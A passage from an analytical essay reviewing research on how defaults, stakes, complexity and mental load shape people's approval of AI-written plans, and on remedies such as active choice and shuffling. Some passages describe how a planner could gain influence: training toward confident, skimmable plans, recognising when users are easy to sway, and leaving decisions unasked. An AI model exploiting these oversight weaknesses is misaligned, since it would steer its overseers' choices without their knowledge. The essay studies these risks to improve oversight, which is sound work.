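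Extra effort probably helped with the trick questions because the tempting answer is easy to check. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. Someone who doesn't know how to combine the figures in the cancer question can spend ten minutes on it without making progress. Across the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The students playing for $130 were also hardly more confident in their answers, so some of them may have realised that the extra time hadn't helped.

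A manager could therefore study a planner's cost estimate for longer because so much depends on it, and remain just as anchored. But the students worked alone and couldn't buy help. A company with $50 million at stake can pay someone who hasn't seen the planner's figure to make another estimate. The tasks also had correct answers, whereas choosing a plan depends partly on what one wants. Enke and colleagues note that behaviour often changes a great deal with the stakes when people choose between risks or bargain with each other.

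None of the Nairobi tasks included a default or a recommendation. The savings trial in Afghanistan did include a default, and its effect shrank but remained substantial when the employer offered to match more of what people saved. A larger gain can weaken a default only if people know about it, and in the American drug insurance programme, where most members never looked at the alternatives, having more to gain made almost no difference.

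### When a mistake is public

The Nairobi students earned money for being right. Managers and officials may care more about avoiding mistakes they can be blamed for, and raising the stakes of being blamed can have the opposite effect.

Suppose the manager who thinks an AI's recommended plan is 5 percentage points more likely to fail than another plan will get a bonus if the plan she chooses succeeds. Choosing the other plan earns her an extra 5 percent of the bonus on average, which is $500 if the bonus is $10,000 and $5,000 if it is $100,000. She therefore has more reason to overrule the AI when the bonus is larger.

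Now suppose there is no bonus and she cares only about blame. Because following the AI partly protects her, she expects 1 unit of blame for the recommended plan and 1.5 for the other, as before. If the decision becomes ten times as prominent and all the blame grows in proportion, the figures are 10 and 15. She now has ten times as much reason to choose the recommended plan, even though she thinks it is worse. Albright similarly explained the Kentucky bail results in terms of who takes the blame.

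Elections raise the stakes for judges in this second sense, because a crime by someone they released can end their careers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared judges up for re-election with colleagues who weren't. The sample covers 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. An algorithm recommended detention in 20 percent of cases, but two-thirds of those defendants got out before trial.

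Just before the election, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The change almost certainly came from the election, since the algorithm can't have become more trustworthy for only a few months.

It is less clear that the judges were deferring to the algorithm. They may have become harsher toward defendants who looked dangerous, and these are the people an algorithm recommends detaining. Cases where it recommended release could help distinguish the two explanations, because judges who wanted protection from blame would follow that advice more often too, while judges who feared looking soft would follow it less.

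Angelova and colleagues also found little change in how often defendants missed court or committed new crimes. They conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. This is somewhat surprising, because they had found in their earlier study that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, which suggests that following it more often should have helped.

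But an improvement would have been hard to detect. According to the online appendix by Angelova and colleagues, the judges up for re-election heard 9,513 of the cases, or about 865 a quarter. About 170 of those 865 would have come with a recommendation to detain. If the judges had jailed 17 more of those 170 defendants, and a third of the 17 would otherwise have missed court or offended, the rate of missed court dates and offenses across all their cases that quarter would have fallen by only about 0.7 percentage points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that public scrutiny changes whether judges follow advice than it is evidence that following the advice did no good.

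### Not knowing what is best

Complexity could increase the influence of presentation by making people less sure of their own judgment. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured this cognitive uncertainty by asking people how sure they were that they had made the best decision for themselves. It differs from uncertainty about the world, since a gambler who knows that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads may still not know how much to pay for a bet on it. VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty* gives the example of someone who hears a central bank's announcement and isn't sure how far to revise her forecasts.

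People who are unsure in this way seem to begin from some rough answer and adjust it too little. Enke (2022) writes the average decision as

λ × best decision + (1 − λ) × mental default,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and falls as people become less certain. The mental default is the answer a person starts from before working on the problem. It need not be an option that anyone preselected.

Suppose one plan has a 60 percent chance of success and another has a 90 percent chance. A manager who starts from "about fifty-fifty" and has a λ of 0.5 will act as if the chances were 55 and 70 percent, so the better plan's advantage shrinks from 30 points to 15. If the comparison were harder and her λ fell to 0.2, she would act as if the chances were 52 and 58 percent, and a small effect from how the plans are presented could then decide her choice.

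Enke and Graeber found this pattern in choices between gambles, judgments of probability and economic forecasts. People who reported more uncertainty, or who were given a more complex version of the problem, responded less to the actual probabilities. An earlier version of their work also describes experiments that changed the mental default. Complexity matters in the cancer question because people may have difficulty applying Bayes' rule, the formula that gives the correct answer, and so put more weight on their mental default (Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich, 2026).

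Complex plans would make people rely more on a planner's recommendation if the recommended plan became their starting point. If they started somewhere else, complexity would mainly make them less sensitive to the differences between plans, and some might choose almost at random or put off deciding.

More direct evidence comes from choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (2021) reports that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This suggests that advice counts for more when people doubt themselves, but the nervous people may have differed in other ways, such as being more trusting in general. The result also doesn't show that they followed the advice too often, since listening to an expert can be sensible when you aren't sure.

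### Two seconds to decide

A person with too little time faces a hard choice even if the options are simple. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, gave people an extra 10 cents and asked whether they would donate it to a charity for children with cancer. For a randomly chosen half, the preset answer was to donate, and for the others it was to keep the money. In most of the experiments, some people had two seconds to answer while others could take as long as they liked. These are the percentages who donated, combining all the experiments and pilot studies:

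| Time to answer | Preset to donate | Preset to keep | Presentation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 78 | 33 | 45 points |
| Longer | 61 | 51 | 10 points |

The simplest explanation is that some people given only two seconds didn't answer in time. In one experiment, they took 2.0 seconds on average with hardly any variation, as would happen if the page often moved on before they clicked. In another, the effect was 46 points among people who knew about the limit and 65 among those who didn't know and so had no reason to hurry.

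White and colleagues doubt this explanation because participants with less time did not report feeling less able to choose. They suggest that people who knew about the limit recognised the pressure to accept the default and resisted it. The results can't rule out either account. It may not matter which is right for a planner that acts unless somebody objects within 24 hours, because the plan goes ahead whether the manager was persuaded or hadn't finished reading it.

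The experiments provide little evidence about decisions that take longer. Even with unlimited time, people in two of the experiments spent about six seconds on average, presumably because only 10 cents was at stake. White and colleagues mention two earlier tests in which people decided more slowly. In the light-bulb experiment, the default influenced people who took about a minute as much as those who took 20 seconds. In a study of hotel amenities, suggesting that people take at least a minute didn't change how many kept the default, but people took around five minutes with or without the suggestion.

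White and colleagues list ten other default studies as examples. All three that involved quick decisions, such as tipping a taxi driver, found that people tended to keep the default. Of the seven that involved slower decisions, two found the same, two found no effect and three found that making an option the default made at least some people less likely to choose it. When researchers asked parents about vaccinating their sons against human papillomavirus, 52 percent agreed if vaccination was the default and 75 percent if it wasn't. Parents who feel strongly about a medical decision may resent someone else making it for them.

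This list is not a systematic sample, and the slow decisions differed from the quick ones in much more than time. One of the slow decisions, enrolment in the American pension plan, did show a default effect even though employees had months to act, so extra time evidently doesn't help people who don't use it.

### A demanding conversation before the choice

A conversation with an AI can tire someone out before any options appear. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, randomly assigned 1,648 people to an easy or a demanding conversation with a chatbot, then gave them a choice on a different subject. The easy conversation was a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Do you like listening to pop music?" In the demanding one, the chatbot described several musicians in terms of one another. The third, for example,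 performed as many shows as the second for half the first one's pay. Participants had to compare the musicians and remember the details of the fourth. They rated this conversation as much more mentally demanding, by about one standard deviation.

Three of the choices tested framing, or describing the same situation in different ways. The other three tested status quo bias, the tendency to keep what one already has. In one of these, participants imagined teaching at College A and receiving an offer from College B, or the reverse. Like a preselected option, a current job is what a person ends up with by doing nothing, though the two are not quite the same.

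| Choice | What varied | Effect after easy conversation | Effect after demanding conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans for saving lives | Wording of the outcomes | 10 points | 36 points |
| Car or public transport | Presence of an environmental message | 11 points | 28 points |
| Two restaurants | Distance in miles or minutes | 15 points | 7 points |
| Two road-safety budgets | Which one was current | 37 points | 32 points |
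| Two teaching jobs | Which one was current | 17 points | 14 points |
| Two investments | Which one was current | 52 points | 59 points |

The framing figures are approximate conversions of the published effect sizes, assuming that people were fairly evenly divided. The status quo figures come from counts in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), which describes only the 1,100 people who faced those choices. These people were also in the larger sample, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about the status quo.

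Pilli and Nallur conclude that the demanding conversation strengthened two of the framing effects and made no difference to status quo bias. The conclusion about framing is less secure than it looks, partly because each framing figure compares two groups of only about 45 people. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Both papers report the same data for the status quo choices, but the intervals in the larger paper are half as wide as those in the smaller one, and the wider intervals fit the size of the groups. If the framing intervals are too narrow in the same way, both increases could be due to chance, although the result for the life-saving plans would be borderline.

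The experiment could also have missed an effect on status quo bias. For the road-safety budgets, the change from 37 to 32 points has an interval from a fall of about 28 points to a rise of about 17, so the demanding conversation could have made people considerably more or less attached to the current budget.

Pilli and Nallur report no status quo bias in the investment choice, but their counts show the largest effect of all there. After the easy conversation, 74 percent of people who already had the moderate-risk investment kept it, and 78 percent of those who already had the high-risk one kept that. The published effect size seems to compare these two percentages with each other. If the counts are correct, the percentages are nearly equal because most people kept whatever they had. Whether the reported result or the counts are right, the demanding conversation made no clear difference.

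*The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 756 participants. Harder conversations moved the effects in the expected direction, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case. White and colleagues cite another study in which giving people something else to think about did not make them more likely to choose the default. Mental load may make people more sensitive to wording, but studies have not so far established that it affects whether they keep a default.

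In the larger 2026 paper, language models also predicted each participant's choice. Their predictions were significantly more accurate for several of the choices when the models could read the preceding conversation. An AI planner might therefore learn to recognise when a user is easy to sway, and a developer could have it suggest a break then or present its preferred plan.

These experiments varied how much people had on their minds, but the choice was always between two briefly described options. Complexity, meaning how hard it is to tell which option is best, therefore stayed about the same. Choosing among twenty plans that differ in cost, speed and risk would be difficult even for someone with nothing else on their mind.

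### An illustration of stakes and complexity together

A simple calculation can show how stakes and complexity might interact. It extends the earlier model, in which a person leaves the default if the expected gain outweighs the burden of switching. The numbers are invented, so the calculation illustrates a possible mechanism and is not an estimate.

A planner preselects and recommends one plan, and offers one alternative. The alternative's true advantage over the recommended plan varies from case to case along a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The alternative is therefore better half the time. The chooser makes her own assessment of its advantage, x, which equals the true advantage plus a random error. She also wrongly assumes that the recommended plan is better by 0.5 on average. Her final estimate combines the two:

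estimate = w × x − (1 − w) × 0.5.

This has the same form as Enke's formula, with w in place of λ and the recommendation supplying the mental default. Switching takes effort worth 0.5. If S stands for the stakes, the chooser switches when S × estimate is more than 0.5, or in other words when

estimate > 0.5 / S.

When the choice is easy to judge, her error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and w is 0.8. When it is hard, the standard deviation is 2 and w is 0.2. Both weights are sensible for errors of those sizes, so her only mistake is giving the recommended plan too much credit.

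At stakes of 10, for example, she switches if her estimate is above 0.05. In the easy case this means that 0.8x − 0.1 must be more than 0.05, so x must be more than 0.19. Her assessments have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12, which puts 0.19 about 0.17 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, 43 percent of cases lie above that point. In the hard case, 0.2x − 0.4 must be more than 0.05, so x must be more than 2.25. The standard deviation is now √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, and only 16 percent of cases lie high enough. The same steps give the other percentages:

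| | Stakes of 1 | Stakes of 10 | Stakes without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative is worth the effort of switching | 31 | 48 | 50 |
| Chooser switches, easy to judge | 25 | 43 | 46 |
| Chooser switches, hard to judge | 2 | 16 | 19 |

Raising the stakes from 1 to 10 makes the effort of switching almost irrelevant, and many more people switch. Raising them further has very little effect. Even with unlimited stakes, only 19 percent switch in the hard case, because the chooser still overrates the recommended plan. If the planner had recommended the other plan, the percentages would be reversed. The presentation effect at unlimited stakes is therefore about 9 percentage points when the choice is easy to judge and 63 when it is hard.

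Better judgment increases switching much more than higher stakes do. At stakes of 10, making the hard choice easy raises switching from 16 to 43 percent, whereas making the stakes unlimited raises it only to 19 percent. So higher stakes would help most if they led the chooser to commission an independent forecast or run a small trial. Judging by the students in Nairobi, thinking harder might not be enough.

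With unlimited stakes and without the undeserved credit, half the choosers would switch whether the choice was easy or hard to judge, which is the right proportion. But they would end up with the better plan about 85 percent of the time when the choice was easy and only 65 percent when it was hard.

The results depend on the assumption that the chooser's trust is misplaced. If the planner's recommended plan really were better by 0.5 on average, her estimate would be correct. She would still rarely switch in the hard case, and she would be right not to. A developer who sees low switching rates on important, complex decisions therefore can't tell from the rates alone whether the planner is excellent or its users trust it too much.

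### What nobody has tested

Researchers have shown that large rewards leave anchoring roughly as strong as before, and that a stronger financial incentive can shrink a default effect without removing it. They have also shown that judges facing an election follow advice to detain more often. People may rely more on an AI's recommended plan when the choice is harder, which is plausible but inferred mostly from studies of gambles, forecasts and payments over time. None of these studies varied stakes and complexity separately while having people choose among plans written by an AI.

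To test whether the effects grow with stakes and complexity, researchers could randomly choose which plan the AI recommends and vary how many trade-offs the plans involve. They could vary the stakes by paying some participants more for choosing well, and test the fear of blame separately by telling others that they would have to explain a bad result to a supervisor.

A study of whether a recommendation's effect differs between easy and hard choices would have to be much larger than the chatbot studies. To estimate that difference to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each of four groups. With 60 people in each group, as in some of the status quo comparisons, the margin of error is about 25 points, so the effect could double without researchers being able to tell.

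## When the option is a whole plan of action

Unlike ticking a box, approving a plan settles many questions at once. Suppose a hospital asks an AI planner how to replace its patient-records system. The plan will include a supplier, a budget, a date for the switch, a rule for which old records to keep and a fallback for days when the new system fails. The managers will judge the plan from the planner's own description, and they may not know for two or three years whether it was a good one. They may also approve smaller plans from the same planner every morning.

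Most of these differences should make presentation more influential. A bundle of decisions gives the planner more chances to influence the outcome, late results make mistakes harder to notice, and a planner that writes the description controls what the managers look at. Daily use could strengthen or weaken this influence, since people might stop paying attention or learn the planner's weaknesses. The closest experiments gave people one AI-written plan or piece of work at a time, so they can't show how often people would have chosen a different plan from a menu.

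### Twenty decisions and one approval

Suppose the hospital's plan contains 20 separate two-way decisions, such as whether to train staff before or after the switch, and the planner has preselected an answer to each. If each preselection has the average effect of a default, about 27 points, then each of the manager's answers has at least a 27 percent chance of turning on the preselection. In other words, she would have given the other answer if the planner had preselected that one. On average, at least

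20 × 0.27 = 5.4

of her 20 answers would turn on what the planner preselected. If the decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is at most

0.73²⁰ = 0.0018,

or about 0.2 percent. With an effect of exactly 27 points, the number would fall between 2 and 9 about 96 percent of the time.

She would have given some of these 5.4 answers anyway, about half of them if people who follow preselections would otherwise divide evenly between the two answers.

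The calculation also assumes that the average default effect applies to the details of a plan, which nobody has tested. If the effect were only 10 percentage points, the preselection would change two decisions on average, and the chance that it changed none would rise to 12 percent.

The least realistic assumption is that the 20 answers are independent. Choosing a supplier may also settle the budget and the date, and a manager in a hurry may leave all 20 answers as they are. In the extreme case, a single decision determines all 20 answers. An average of 5.4 answers still depend on the preselection, but there is a 73 percent chance that none do and a 27 percent chance that all 20 do.

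The planner also has to present each decision as a choice. If it asks the manager about five and writes the other 15 into the text as settled, she controls those 15 only if she notices them and objects. If she doesn't, the planner decides those 15 outright, and an average of 1.35 of the remaining five depend on its preselections, for a total of about 16 of the 20 decisions. Not asking about a decision therefore gives the planner much more influence over it than preselecting an answer does.

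A menu of complete plans similarly limits how much the planner can learn from the manager's choice. Twenty decisions with two options each can combine into more than a million plans. When the manager picks one plan out of four, the planner learns only as much as it would from the answers to two yes-or-no questions. That may be enough if the planner already understands what the hospital needs, but little of that understanding can come from the manager's choice.

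### Whether people repair a flawed plan

The obvious remedy is to let people edit the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An assistant running GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Of the participants, 121 could edit the plans first, while the other 127 had to accept them as written. About half of each group could also correct the assistant's actions as it went.

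The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was flawed and three for which it was good. They rated every plan from 1 to 5, before and after editing:

| Task | Rating of the AI's plan | Average rating after editing | Trusted the plan, no editing allowed | Correct result, no human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 84% | 78% |
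| Television repair | 3 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 94% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 96% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 85% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 81% | 6% |

Editing improved only one of the three flawed plans, the one for currency exchanges. The assistant had put two transactions into one step but could carry out only one action per step, so splitting the step in two would have fixed the plan. He and colleagues report average ratings, not how many people made this repair, but the average rose by about as much as it would if one person in nine had improved the plan from a 2 to a 5 and everybody else had left it alone. Consistent with that estimate, about one in nine of the people who could edit the plan got both exchanges done, while none of those who couldn't edit it did.

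Editing also made some good plans worse. The average rating of the good plans fell by nearly 0.4 points, and a plan made worse can lose between 1 and 4 points, so people must have worsened between 10 and 40 percent of them. For the alarms, 92 percent of results were correct when people couldn't edit the plan, compared with 78 percent when they could.

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. But participants had trouble telling which plans needed changing. On average, 87 percent of those who couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans to produce a correct result, the same share that trusted the good ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed plan for the credit card usually worked. But the flawed plan for the currency exchanges never worked, and 84 percent trusted it.

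These percentages measure trust, because participants gave a yes-or-no opinion and had no second plan to choose. The researchers also didn't vary what the assistant proposed for a given task, so the results can't be used to calculate whether or how much presentation mattered. But one participant's comment suggests that the AI's draft worked as a default: "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

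GPT-3.5 made mistakes that current models would avoid, and the bonus for a good plan was only 5 pence. With a better planner, people would have fewer flawed plans to repair, but more good plans that they could make worse by changing them. The remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find.

### When the planner describes its own plan

A manager can't inspect a plan the way a shopper inspects a jar of jam. She has only the description, and she must assume that it matches what will happen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a review of research on human oversight, report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by itself.)

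The finding comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers. The researchers found that developers reviewing finished work relied heavily on the plan and assumed that a good plan meant good code, and they cite five of the 17 for this habit. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Passi also co-wrote the review, so it doesn't confirm the finding independently. Interviews like these can show that a habit exists among heavy users, but not how common it is.

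The trip to Japan shows how the habit can mislead. He and colleagues gave the assistant's plan the top rating, yet working alone, the assistant produced a correct result only 6 percent of the time. It usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across tasks and participants, 235 of the 717 top-rated plans ended in a wrong result. Newer agents probably follow their plans more closely, but the manager still couldn't tell from reading a plan whether the agent had failed to follow it.

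An honest explanation might help her. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, had 30 people judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Participants correctly accepted or rejected GPT-4o's plans 76 percent of the time, and 88 percent of the time when the plans came with an explanation.

That improvement means little for a real planner, because the researchers wrote truthful explanations that stated whether each plan was right or wrong, and participants read them before deciding. A real planner that could identify its wrong plans this reliably could avoid proposing them. Surprisingly, participants still got 12 percent wrong. The experiment measured trust and the acceptance of single plans, so it too leaves open how people would choose among several.

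Such studies are often small. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a study of people planning jointly with several AI agents, had 13 participants, all from one industrial research lab.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the descriptions could change over time. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. Tired reviewers approve plans that are short, confident and easy to skim, so training on their approvals would produce more such plans, which would then get less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues offer no data showing that this has happened, but Drexler warned about the same incentive, in which a planner gains by making its plans more acceptable whether or not they are better.

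### Results that come late, or every few minutes

People can correct for a misleading description if they find out how the work turned out. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. One task in each round had a silent defect, meaning the agent's code broke a written requirement but passed the automatic tests. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

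Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, in 18 of 35 in the second. They didn't check more often, as more than 90 percent of attempts in both rounds included some check beyond the compulsory test. But the share of participants who ran a check aimed at something the task might get wrong rose from half to nearly two-thirds. They also became better at recognising a defect when a check revealed it.

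This improvement is the best sign that people learn from seeing their results, but practice may explain part of it, because the researchers showed everyone their results and had no comparison group. Participants' confidence hardly changed. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the defect.

The participants could run the finished code they were reviewing. A hospital can't test its plan this way before approving it, and it sees results years later, only for the plan it chose. If the new system comes in late, the managers won't know whether the rejected plan would have taken even longer.

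Chance slows learning further. The manager in the earlier example suspects that the AI's recommended plans fail 20 percent of the time and the alternatives 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming this with the usual statistical test, she would need the results of about 900 plans of each kind, far more than someone who approves one strategic plan a year will ever see.

People who approve an AI's work all day get far more practice, but they may also stop checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which regularly asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and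 about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Still, a fall from 17 to 5 percent is what we would expect if approving had become a habit.

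Dissanayake and colleagues found hints of the same thing. When a silent defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one successful task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference may not hold up. If it does, even one success may make people less careful.

Daily use should therefore weaken the planner's influence when people quickly see clear results, and strengthen it when a long run of good plans gives them no reason to check closely. Strategic plans offer the least chance to learn from results. A manager who approves the planner's minor proposals every day could approve the yearly strategic plan, which matters most, out of habit.

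### Which goals the user can protect

But people do push back on plans. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted plans with their agents. They asked why the agent had proposed two classes (units of code) where one might do, and sent plans back for more detail. One wrote the central piece of code himself when the agent kept failing to do what he intended. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests for permission.

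Users reject 39 percent of plans, so they clearly don't accept them by reflex. But a plan gives them more to object to, so they may scrutinize each decision in it no more closely than a permission request, which they refuse 3 percent of the time. If they objected to each decision at that rate, they would reject 39 percent of plans with 16 independent decisions, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ is 0.39. Anthropic also doesn't define a rejection, so the reported 39 percent may include requests for small changes.

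Rejecting plans works best when the user has a firm goal and can check each plan's text against it. If the hospital has ruled out spending more than $20 million, its managers will turn down a $25 million plan whether it is listed first, listed last or preselected. A firm rule against closing the emergency department overnight would protect them in the same way, provided the plan mentions the closure.

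Having a clear goal isn't enough if checking a plan against it takes work. The request for the trip to Japan listed the sights to visit and a maximum hotel budget. Participants who could correct the assistant as it worked got a correct result only about 22 percent of the time. That was much better than 6 percent, but most of them still accepted a result that didn't match the instructions in front of them.

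Asking for another plan helps if the new one really differs. In one part of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants could have the language model rewrite a plan from a step they picked. After the rewrite, their average trust in the planner was higher than when they judged the same model's plans without being able to revise them (4.5 versus 3.9 out of 7), but they judged fewer plans correctly (69 versus 76 percent). With 30 participants, both differences could be due to chance. In any case, the same model wrote the new version, which was no more likely to be right. If the hospital rejects a plan because of its price, the planner may find a cheaper supplier and leave most other decisions unchanged.

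Goals that the user hasn't settled get the least protection. The managers may have no view on how much delay they would accept for a lower risk of losing records until they read a plan that makes that tradeoff. They then have no basis for rejecting the plan's tradeoff as wrong, and they may adopt the one in the first plan they read.

Being able to reject individual decisions also doesn't protect a goal that no single decision threatens. Suppose the planner recommends an outside contractor over the hospital's own staff for data entry, training, repairs and a dozen other jobs. The managers approve every choice because each is reasonable and slightly cheaper, and three years later nobody at the hospital knows how to run the system.

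## What weakens the influence of presentation

To reduce the influence of presentation on the hospital's managers, a developer can remove the planner's preselected plan, warn managers about it, make them think before they approve, shuffle the list of proposals or add a second AI. Each remedy addresses only some causes of presentation effects, and most take time or lose part of the benefit of good advice.

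### Requiring a choice

Requiring people to state a choice removes the default and therefore its effect. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that had unintentionally done this. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The form came with legally required tax and employment papers, and the personnel department reminded anyone who forgot it. Only 5 percent failed to return it. The company then moved pensions to a telephone system, and new employees had to call if they wanted to join, which made not joining the default.

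Initial enrolment in the savings plan was 28 percentage points higher among people who had to return a form than among those who had to call to enrol. Within three months, the first group reached savings rates that would have taken 30 months under the telephone system. The form also let people choose their own rate, whereas automatic enrolment keeps many people at a rate someone else chose.

However, two things changed at once. Employees no longer had to answer, and joining the plan now took a phone call instead of a form already in front of them. Carroll and colleagues had no data to separate the two effects. They think 28 points is, if anything, an underestimate, because the company improved the plan at the same time, for example by letting members borrow from it.

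Active choice makes everyone decide, including people who would gladly leave the decision to someone competent. In Carroll and colleagues' model, active choice suits procrastinators whose needs differ widely, as when some are young single parents short of cash and others are older workers who urgently need to save. A default suits people who know too little to choose well.

Some decisions in a plan for the hospital call for an active choice, and others call for a default. The managers know better than the planner how much delay they would accept for a lower risk of losing records, so the planner could require them to answer that question. They may know very little about backup software, so the planner could preselect an option for them. If the planner required an answer to all 20 decisions, the managers would need five hours at 15 minutes each, and they might well start clicking through the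 questions without considering them.

### Telling people about the default

Warnings take less effort, but they seem to do little to weaken the influence of presentation. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive that had preselected answers. An advance directive records the medical treatment someone would want if they became too ill to say. The study told some people about the defaults beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced both groups. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns and colleagues, 2018) tested a preselected contribution to cutting carbon emissions. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both, made no significant difference to its effect. The sponsorship labels and warning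 in the book-buying chat had a similarly weak effect.

A warning probably has so little effect because it doesn't remove the causes of the default effect. Comparing the options still takes as much work, and people still don't know what they would have chosen without the default, so those who want to correct for its influence can't know how much to adjust. If the warning explains that experts favour the preselected option, it may even strengthen the implied endorsement.

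Disclosure is still worth having, because people can object to an influence only if they know about it. But a developer who adds a warning should expect users' choices to stay about the same.

### Making people question the plan

Judging before seeing the advice looks more promising, since it made the trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading recommendations. But it may also make people benefit less from good advice, as the doctors' results suggested. The method is also hard to apply to a whole plan. A manager can write down what she expects the new records system to cost, but she can't make 20 decisions herself every time she wants to check the planner's.

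She could instead answer questions about the plan after reading it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers had planted a different error in each of three plans: a wrong step, a missing step and irrelevant steps. Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. They then answered their group's questions, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

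One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who imagined a step failing accepted it most often. The published statistics imply a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. Neither group differed detectably from the people who were given no questions, so the comparison mainly shows that one exercise was better than the other. The comparison also counts each person's three verdicts as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

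A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate verdict by more than half compared with no questions. But it also reverses the raw results' ranking of all four groups and, again contrary to the raw results, has people judging flawed plans more accurately than sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong verdicts as right ones. If so, looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of a wrong verdict, and the study is stronger evidence for the exercise than its authors claim.

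Uneven dropout is another problem. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group given the assumptions exercise. If equal numbers started, at least a quarter of the assumptions group quit, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

The exercises seem to have taken little effort, since ratings of overall mental load did not differ detectably among the four groups. People found the two exercises combined the most helpful, although the combination did not detectably reduce their acceptance of flawed work. A developer who picked the option that users liked best would therefore probably pick the wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues cite a similar conflict in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), where the designs that best reduced overreliance were often the ones that people found frustrating.

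### Random order and equal detail

Shuffling the plans separately for each user stops any plan from gaining an advantage from its position. In the earlier example of five equally good items, the first got 30 users in 100 and the last got 7. If the order were shuffled for each user, each item would get about 17.

Each user would still choose largely by position, though. Shuffling makes that influence fair across many users, but a company making one strategic choice sees only one order, so luck replaces any bias the developer or planner might have had. The company can do better by giving five managers the same plans in five different orders. If each manager prefers the plan at the top of her own list, the order is determining their choices.

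A random order also discards the planner's information about which plans are best, just as it discarded useful information in Greminger's hotel simulations. The loss is small if the menu has four plans that the user will read anyway, but it could be large if the menu has 40.

A detailed plan also has an advantage over a sketchy one because the user doesn't have to fill in the gaps. Describing every plan in equal detail removes that advantage. The planner can do this with little effort, but the user has to read the result, and someone given five ten-page plans may just accept the first. A table with the same rows for every plan would keep most of the benefit with less to read.

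But descriptions of equal length can still favor one plan. The planner could spend 200 words on the strengths of one plan and 200 on the risks of another, much as the chatbots in the book experiment attached caveats to the titles they weren't promoting. Neither remedy can add a plan that the planner didn't write.

### Asking an AI for help

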